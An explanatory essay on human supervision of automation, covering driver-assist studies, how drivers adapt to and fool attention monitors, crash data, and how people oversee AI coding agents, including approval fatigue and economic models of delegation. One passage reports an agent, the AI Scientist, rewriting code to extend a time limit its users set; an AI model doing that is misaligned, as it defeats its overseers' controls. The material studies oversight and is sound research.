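Experiments with AI advice seldom last long enough to show what people do once a tool is familiar. Researchers have filmed drivers in ordinary traffic for a month at a time, recording the same person in the same car with the automation on and off. Driving therefore gives the most direct comparison of attention with and without an AI.

### Watching at Level 2, taking over at Level 3

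Volvo's Pilot Assist, Ford's BlueCruise, and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems, so drivers have to supervise them throughout the trip. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel with some of them, but must still watch the road.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot lets the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. In late 2025, it had Level 3 certification for certain stretches of highway in California, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025).

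Unlike a Level 3 car, a Level 2 car doesn't have to recognise the situations it can't handle, and its driver may not know what they are. Ford designed the cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Ford also did not expect the car's separate emergency brake to recognise a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed. These details come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on two crashes in which a Mach-E did not slow down for a stationary vehicle.

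### A month with a Volvo

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 29 drivers from the Boston area each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that studies road safety, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They told the drivers to treat the car as their own. Analysts then reviewed the video and recorded every moment when a driver was doing something else that needed eyes or hands, such as holding a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. They included only driving above 25 mph on roads with entrance and exit ramps, which left 139 hours.

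Volvo updated Pilot Assist twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on other tasks.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
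| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Even without automation, drivers spent 10 to 19% of their time on something other than driving. Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system, but more distracted with it by the second fortnight. Group C had no such cautious period. Its training had put more emphasis on the system's benefits, while the training for groups A and B had stressed its limits. Group C also used the system for 18 hours in the first fortnight, compared with about two hours in each of the other groups. The researchers could not tell how much each difference mattered.

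Reagan and colleagues conclude that drivers show "reliably less attention to the road" with partial automation. The direction of the difference is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain. In the last two weeks, group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 36 minutes, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, grooming and the like, and a few meals could account for it. After the researchers allowed for differences between drivers, the gap between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant for group B in weeks 3–4 and for group C in weeks 1–2. The gaps for groups A and C in weeks 3–4 could be due to chance.

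The same caution applies to the figure IIHS publicised from an earlier analysis of the first ten drivers. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that they became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. In the newer analysis, group A had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with the system in weeks 3–4 and 0.6% without it. Group B almost never took both hands off.

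Two other factors complicate the comparison. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, perhaps because they got used to the car and its cameras, so not all of the increase over the month comes from automation. Drivers also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist. Someone about to unwrap a sandwich may well turn it on first, so distraction can be a reason for using automation as well as a result of it.

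The NTSB cites two other on-road studies with similar results, by Gaspar and Carney in 2019 and by Morando and colleagues in 2021. In both, drivers using Level 2 systems took longer glances away from the road, on average and at the extreme.

### How a car checks on its driver

Carmakers, like researchers, have to rely on indirect measures of attention. Some use a sensor in the steering column or wheel to detect turning force. Others point a camera at the driver's eyes and head to estimate where the driver is looking.

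*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on 14 drivers who were given 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month. None had used partial automation before. Tesla's Autopilot monitored them through a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, a message on the central screen prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who ignored the message usually heard a tone after about 15 seconds. A continuous alarm followed, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

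Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, and 98% of these ended at the silent first stage. The rate of first-stage reminders rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while the rate of escalated ones fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car reminded them. In the seconds around a first-stage reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Drivers responded no faster, but they let go of the wheel about a second sooner once the reminder stopped.

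Drivers could clear a silent message by nudging the wheel, but a lockout took away Autopilot for the rest of the trip, so they put up with more silent messages and avoided lockouts. Lockouts also became rarer, falling from nine in the first week to one in the last. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, however, so the trend mostly reflects that driver learning to avoid them.

The steering sensor was also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't pushing it. Drivers sometimes used a knee to silence the reminders. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the central screen, where the message appeared. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

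Mueller and colleagues examined only the seconds around the reminders, so their study doesn't measure attention over whole trips or compare it with manual driving. It does show that drivers adapt within weeks to what the car measures.

### What cameras miss

The Mach-E used a camera to record where the driver's eyes pointed, and gave a warning when the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds. A glance back of 0.2 seconds reset the clock. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance back for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without a warning.

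In February 2024, a driver using hands-free BlueCruise in San Antonio came close to this pattern before his car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the camera recorded him looking at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road reset the timer, but none was long enough for him to make sense of what was ahead. A car in front of him had swerved around the Honda moments earlier.

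A week later, a crash in Philadelphia killed two people. The camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the final five seconds. She was impaired and speeding, and was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone stare at a phone in the same position in an identical car, the system classified that person as looking through the windscreen.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars with stricter monitoring, which must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard should have warned him about the accumulated glances. It is unclear whether he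 would have responded, since he had already received two warnings for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

### Noticing takes longer than reacting

Mueller and colleagues found that drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after a reminder began. A car at 70 mph travels about 80 metres in that time. The average leaves out drivers who did not put a hand back before the reminder ended, so it probably understates how long people take. It also measures only hand movement, and a driver who touches the wheel to stop the reminder may still not know what is on the road.

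Crash records suggest that many drivers had enough time to react but did not use it. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarizes NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that the system was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

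| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on braking, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. An earlier NHTSA review of Teslas that hit emergency vehicles found a similar pattern. The scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds, but none of the 11 drivers with detailed data took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. The cars recorded that all 11 had their hands on the wheel.

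This evidence comes only from crashes. It leaves out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time, so we can't use it to estimate how often Autopilot users fail to notice hazards. In most of these crashes, the driver was unaware of the hazard, a problem that quicker physical reactions would not have fixed.

NHTSA also noted that Autopilot's automatic steering switched off if the driver steered a little, while other manufacturers' systems paused and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It concluded that Tesla checked drivers' attention only weakly while letting them use the system almost without restriction. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

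### Has partial automation prevented crashes?

Distracted drivers may still be safer with partial automation if the car makes up for their lapses. Researchers have to compare crash rates to find out, but nobody assigns drivers to automation at random. People who buy the option may be more careful, and they tend to use it on the easiest roads.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims and works alongside IIHS, first interpreted data on Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as early evidence that the system was preventing crashes, though it did not yet understand how. According to Automotive Fleet, HLDI later attributed an 8% fall in claims for damage to other vehicles to collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and found no additional benefit from ProPILOT Assist. Insurance data provide limited evidence because they don't record whether the system was on or what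 kind of road the car was on, and they include many low-speed bumps (CleanTechnica, 2024).

*Convenience or safety system* (2024), an IIHS study, used police reports and mileage to compare crash rates. On highways, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower rates of rear-end and lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only the simpler safety features. But their rates were also lower on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch the system on, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explained the difference in both places. The researchers found no significant reduction for BMWs with a similar system. IIHS president David Harkey (2024) compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

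The study also did not find the large increase in crashes that might be expected if drivers pay less attention with these systems. The cars may have compensated for some of the lapses. But the crash rates also include all the miles driven manually, which would hide harm as well as benefit. And the vehicles dated from 2013 to 2019, so the results are weak evidence about the far more capable systems of 2026.

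The main figures for drivers using partial automation come from Tesla. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) describes the company's October 2026 safety report, which gives about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD on, 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 0.66 million for the average US driver. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer because it removes differences between new Teslas and the average American car. In that comparison, Teslas with FSD on drove three times as many miles per major collision.

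Even a system that had no effect on safety could produce a gap of this kind. Suppose drivers have one major collision per 4 million miles on highways and one per million miles elsewhere, whether or not they use the system. If highways account for 90% of the miles driven with the system and 30% of the miles driven without it, cars will average about 3.1 million miles between major collisions with the system and 1.3 million without it.

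Road type can't be the whole explanation, since Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* also reports five times fewer collisions away from highways. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may switch it off in bad weather or confusing traffic. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on during the last five seconds before it, so a crash six seconds after a driver took over from a struggling system would count as manual driving.

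The factor of three may well reflect a real benefit, and the gap is large enough that I expect some of it would remain in a better comparison.

It would still describe the car and its driver together, since a person at the wheel was responsible for watching during every one of those miles.

### Supervised driving in late 2026

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and says that the car needs critical interventions 25 times less often than before. Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, said the improvement is hard to notice on a single drive and appears only over millions of miles. The remaining faults are just as hard to notice, so no driver covers enough distance to learn from experience how often they will need to intervene.

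Whether such a car is safer depends on how well drivers supervised the old one. Tesla has not defined a critical intervention, but suppose the new car really does need a driver to prevent a crash only 1/25 as often, and drivers stop watching altogether. Crashes would fall by 60% if drivers used to miss one such moment in ten, but would quadruple if they used to miss one in a hundred.

Tesla has relaxed its driver monitoring in the United States. Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was almost comfortable with letting people text at the wheel. A month later, when a user asked whether FSD now allowed it, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reported both remarks and safety experts' view that the practice is illegal. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the version 15 release notes, which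 include "decreasing strictness" of driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. Crashes do more harm at higher speeds, so the model of chosen attention implies that monitoring should be stricter in those profiles.

A driver who is allowed to look away in light traffic is in something close to a Level 3 car, but without the guaranteed request to take over, and the driver remains responsible. Some drivers will also find it harder to supervise the system. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, points out that the older people who would gain most from the system may be the least able to do so.

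European regulators, by contrast, have tightened their rules. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to warn distracted drivers. In November, the Dutch vehicle authority approved a version of Tesla's system that warns drivers earlier and requires them to hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Ten other countries have recognised the approval, and an EU-wide decision awaits a vote. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, though in March 2026 the NTSB recommended one that would cover accumulated short glances away from the road and phones in the driver's line of sight.

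NHTSA has several open investigations of FSD. The largest covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and concerns glare, fog and other conditions that blind the cameras. NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, when it expanded the inquiry. It is asking whether FSD warns drivers early enough for them to respond. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already and shouldn't need a warning, so the agency is allowing for drivers who aren't watching.

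Individual crashes are harder to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little from them. In another fatal crash, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If it was, the camera failed to detect that the driver was asleep.

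A recent Tesla feature reverses the usual roles by having the person drive while the car keeps watch, a task that people do badly. With an update that Tesla began distributing on 17 November, the car can switch on FSD to avoid a collision if its camera detects that a person driving manually isn't paying enough attention, for instance because they have turned to reach for something on the back seat (Tesla Mag, *« Pas suffisamment attentif »*, 2026).

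### Cars with nothing to supervise

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified it under federal safety standards. Passengers can read, sleep or text because they couldn't steer or brake even if they were watching the road. Their inattention can't make the car more dangerous, so how its safety compares with that of a person driving alone depends on the software and the company that runs it.

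Someone still has to notice the car's mistakes. NHTSA is considering a petition that alleges, based on three social media videos, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. A driver supervising FSD could have braked in such cases.

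## People supervising AI agents

A driver supervising an automated car may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake. Someone using an AI agent can often catch a mistake before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes, and can undo much of what it did. Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an agent can produce work faster than its user can read it.

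Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Supervising agents may be easier for them than for lawyers, for example, because programmers can test code by running it and lawyers have no equivalent way to test a contract.

### Before, during and after the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result.

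People make most of their decisions at the start. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each user message led to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. The user could therefore have 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words to check.

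Once an agent is working, its user can approve or refuse individual actions, or watch and interrupt. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Much of this supervision is aimed at getting the right product, and a developer who does it well may still miss a dangerous action.

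People who review only the finished work can miss how the agent produced it. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes tests of an agent called the AI Scientist, whose users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments ran over the limit, the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster, which someone who read only the results would not have known. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a similar risk by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

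### Do experienced users pay less attention?

Most of the usage data come from when Claude Code still requested approval by default. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

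Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

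The rise in interruptions per turn is weaker evidence of close monitoring than it looks, because experienced users' turns probably contain more work. In Anthropic's later study, each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If experienced and new users in the earlier study resembled these experts and novices, experienced users interrupted about 0.75 times per 100 actions and new users about once. The two studies define experience differently, so this comparison is rough, but interruptions per action may not have risen at all.

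People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to catching mistakes. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse them, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals.

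The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's comparison covered people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least about five a day.

Wu and colleagues looked for evidence that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated in other ways, and found none. These developers approved more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. The survey relies on self-reports, but it covers several products and comes from researchers who do not sell such a product.

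Experienced users probably give each action less attention, and nobody has shown that their monitoring compensates for this. Giving actions less attention may still be reasonable. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People are also less involved when agents do more complex work. Anthropic estimated that a person had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when there are hundreds of steps. Agents can compensate a little by asking for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, an agent asks only when it recognises that it is unsure.

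### How much of the code people read

Nobody has good records of how much AI-written code people read before accepting it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the AI-written code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. At least a fifth therefore gave both answers, and for them careful review presumably means something other than reading every line. The most common review method, which 63% used, was to compare the output with the requirements.

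*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after the developer started using AI agents. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour would take 25 to 50 hours a week.

Developers who read an agent's code carefully did not necessarily review its actions closely. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Deleting a database or reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code cannot replace reviewing the actions.

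### A model of delegating and checking

The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* shows when each of the worker's three options (working by hand, delegating, or delegating and checking) pays best. The worker is right with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. A worker who delegates can put in checking effort *s*, which catches an AI error with probability φ(s). The worker then redoes the job. The chance that delegated work ends up right is

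p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The second term covers cases where the AI was wrong, the worker noticed, and the worker's own attempt succeeded. The worker spends effort on checking, and on redoing the job whenever they catch an error.

The worker and the employer value the result differently. In the paper's main example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12 and counts only 30% of the worker's effort. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The table applies these numbers to a worker who would spend 2 units of effort doing the job by hand.

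| Choice | Job done right | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegate without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check (skilled checker) | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The skilled checker catches 59% of the AI's errors, and the checker and the AI together do better than either would alone. A worker who is poor at spotting errors gains too little from checking to make it worthwhile, so they delegate without checking. This leaves the worker better off than without the AI, but the employer worse off.

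The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all of it or none, and behaviour can change abruptly. Suppose a faster worker, also poor at checking, needs only 1 unit of effort to do the job by hand. Doing it by hand has a payoff of 3.5 and delegating has a payoff of 3.1, so the worker doesn't use the AI. If the AI's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, the payoff from delegating rises to 3.8 and the worker delegates everything. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the share of jobs done right from 75% to 70%. Slightly better checking skills can also lower this share, if they lead a worker to delegate before those skills are good enough to make up for the AI's errors.

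The model assumes that a check never rejects correct work, which makes checking look better than it is. Its basic version also assumes that every job is equally hard, so workers can't single out doubtful cases the way a recruiter can single out borderline scores. In a version where workers can delegate part of a job at a rising cost, the switch is less abrupt, but employers still lose when workers delegate too much.

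There is little evidence for the model. The paper applies it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases and infers that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician matched the experts on 15 cases with the AI's help, and the AI alone matched them on 14, so the 9% estimate depends on a difference of one case. The paper presents this only as an illustration of fitting the model to data.

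### Checking as the scarce input

If agents keep getting cheaper and checking their work doesn't, checking will limit how much useful work gets done. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this idea. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. They conclude that the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check widens.

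Suppose a job takes a person nine hours to do and one hour to check. If an agent does the nine hours of work and takes up almost none of the person's time, the person can complete ten times as many checked jobs. Even a much faster agent would not raise that number further unless the person checked less of its work.

Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to check AI work less. A company that releases unchecked work keeps the savings, while customers or the public bear part of the risk, which is moral hazard on a large scale. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it early in their careers, and those are the tasks companies automate first.

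The argument depends on whether checking has to take human time. In software, tests and other agents already do some of the checking. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to agents more than any other part of supervision, often looking at the work themselves only after several rounds of automated review. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, and so give false confidence. Developers in the 2026 study said that agents and people catch different kinds of errors, which is a reason to keep both. The argument is most convincing where nobody can test the result quickly, which makes it weakest for the kind of programming that produced most of the evidence on agents.

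### When approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. The 97% approval rate does not prove that users have it, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep moving, so it isn't good evidence of trust either.

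Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command is more informative, because the right answer was to refuse. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked most of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had a commercial interest in them.

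The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but if quicker or less careful testers got through more requests, part of the fall would come from differences between testers. Even the early 17% is low, and fatigue from earlier requests can't explain much of that.

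Another explanation is that reading every request is a poor use of time. Suppose one request in 2,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. A user would then spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous request. Some would decide this wasn't worth the time, and others would intend to read but gradually stop paying attention.

Requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

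Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. People who take more risks may run into more incidents, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect warnings to help much.

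### Fewer checks, better placed

Many researchers conclude that agents should send people fewer requests, at points where human judgement matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of every action as already under strain, and lists alternatives such as reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and having agents report when they are unsure. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Passi and Singh, who are more critical of the industry, want deliberate points of friction where a user can inspect or stop the work.

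Developers seem to prefer agents that check in at key milestones. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 chose this option, and two wanted the agent to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently think about plans, although many rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach. The agent also may not follow a plan that the user has approved.

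*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) examined this question in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

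| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model filters requests | 10.0 | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The filtered group saw far fewer requests, most of which they should have refused, but they refused no more of them than people who saw every request. The group with rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

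The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so it could not show the main benefit of fewer requests. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison with that group. Still, the filter selected requests about as well as a filter could, and people did not examine them more carefully.

Some of the approvals may not have been lapses. In each group, between 84% and 100% of the people who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, though nobody had asked for the call. They may well have found the call helpful.

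Other proposals aim to keep reviewers alert or better informed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest rotating people through supervision and training them to recognise fatigue. An employer can also plant sentinel tasks, which the AI is known to fail, to test whether reviewers check its work and reward those who do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests for approval should show whether an action can be undone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. This may be because careful people do both, but seeing what an action will change still gives a user something definite to judge.

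## What an employer can change: decision rights, AI quality and pay

Employers can seldom see how closely a reviewer reads an AI's work, but they can choose who makes the final decision, how good an AI to provide, and what to pay for. These choices affect how much a reviewer gains from making an effort. Economists have modelled all three, but few researchers have tested the models on people at work.

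### Who has the last word

A worker who expects an AI to overrule them has little reason to investigate. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study this by adapting a 1997 model of bosses and employees by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that model's central distinction between formal authority, the right to impose a choice, and real authority, the ability to impose it, which requires information. A well-informed boss might step in at any time, which discourages the employee from finding things out. A boss who stays uninformed in effect promises not to interfere. In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, the boss's information comes from an AI.

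An employer has to choose a project, such as a delivery route or an applicant to hire. The worker's favourite is worth *b* to the worker and αB to the employer. The employer's favourite is worth B to the employer and βb to the worker. A third option is so bad that nobody would choose a project blindly. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how well the worker's and employer's interests agree. (This α is unrelated to the liability share.) The worker's effort, *e*, is the probability that they learn what the projects are worth. The AI learns this with probability E.

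A worker with decision authority picks their own favourite if they find it and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion. If the AI has authority, the employer's favourite goes ahead whenever the AI finds it, and the worker's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing. The worker's best effort satisfies

human authority: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ) × b

AI authority: g′(e) = (1 − E) × b

where g′(e) is the burden of a little more effort. A worker who has authority but finds nothing still gets Eβb on average from the AI's suggestion, so searching is worth *b* minus that amount. Without authority, searching pays off only in the 1 − E of cases where the AI fails. Effort is therefore at least as high under human authority, and a better AI lowers it under both.

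For example, let the burden of effort be ½e², *b* and B both be 1, α be 0.9 and β be 0.5.

| AI's success rate E | Effort, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Employer's payoff, human authority | Employer's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.836 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.952 |

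An AI that succeeds 80% of the time makes this employer worse off than having no AI, even if the worker makes the final decision. The employer benefits from the AI only when its success rate reaches about 89%, and at that level does best to let the AI decide. So in this example, the employer never does best by having the AI advise and the worker decide. The worker, however, does best with the 80% AI as an adviser, with a payoff after effort of 0.58, compared with 0.50 working alone and 0.42 with the same AI in charge.

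The employer loses because this worker, without the AI, tries as hard as possible and always finds a project. If the worker gained only half as much from their favourite project, they would try half as hard. The employer would then get 0.45 without the AI, 0.83 with it as adviser and 0.818 with it in charge. As with drivers and recruiters, AI help does the most harm when people would have been careful without it.

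Athey and colleagues state when the AI should have authority. If E is below α, the condition is

(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ effort under human authority / effort under AI authority

With the 80% AI, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 3, so the worker should decide. If E is at least α, the AI should always decide. (The paper's shortcut for this type of effort cost turns the ratio of efforts upside down, which would give the AI authority here and lower the employer's payoff.)

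In the model, the AI never makes confident mistakes. It either finds the employer's best project or reports that it found nothing, so the worker puts effort into searching for an answer but never into checking one. This is more like the job of a call-centre worker who takes over the questions a chatbot can't answer than that of a programmer who approves an agent's commands.

### Choosing a weaker AI on purpose

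If a better AI makes people try less, an employer might prefer a worse one. Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types by who has authority over the decision and whether the employer wants the best AI available.

- Replacement AI makes the decisions, and the employer wants it to be as good as possible. This suits an AI that nearly always succeeds.
- Augmentation AI advises a human decision-maker, and improvements are welcome. It suits a weaker AI and a worker who shares the employer's goals and whose effort hardly responds to the AI's quality.
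- Unreliable AI makes the decisions, but the employer deliberately keeps it worse than it could be so that the worker stays ready for the cases it misses.
- Antagonistic AI advises a human decision-maker and is biased towards options the worker dislikes. The worker tries harder in order to avoid relying on it.

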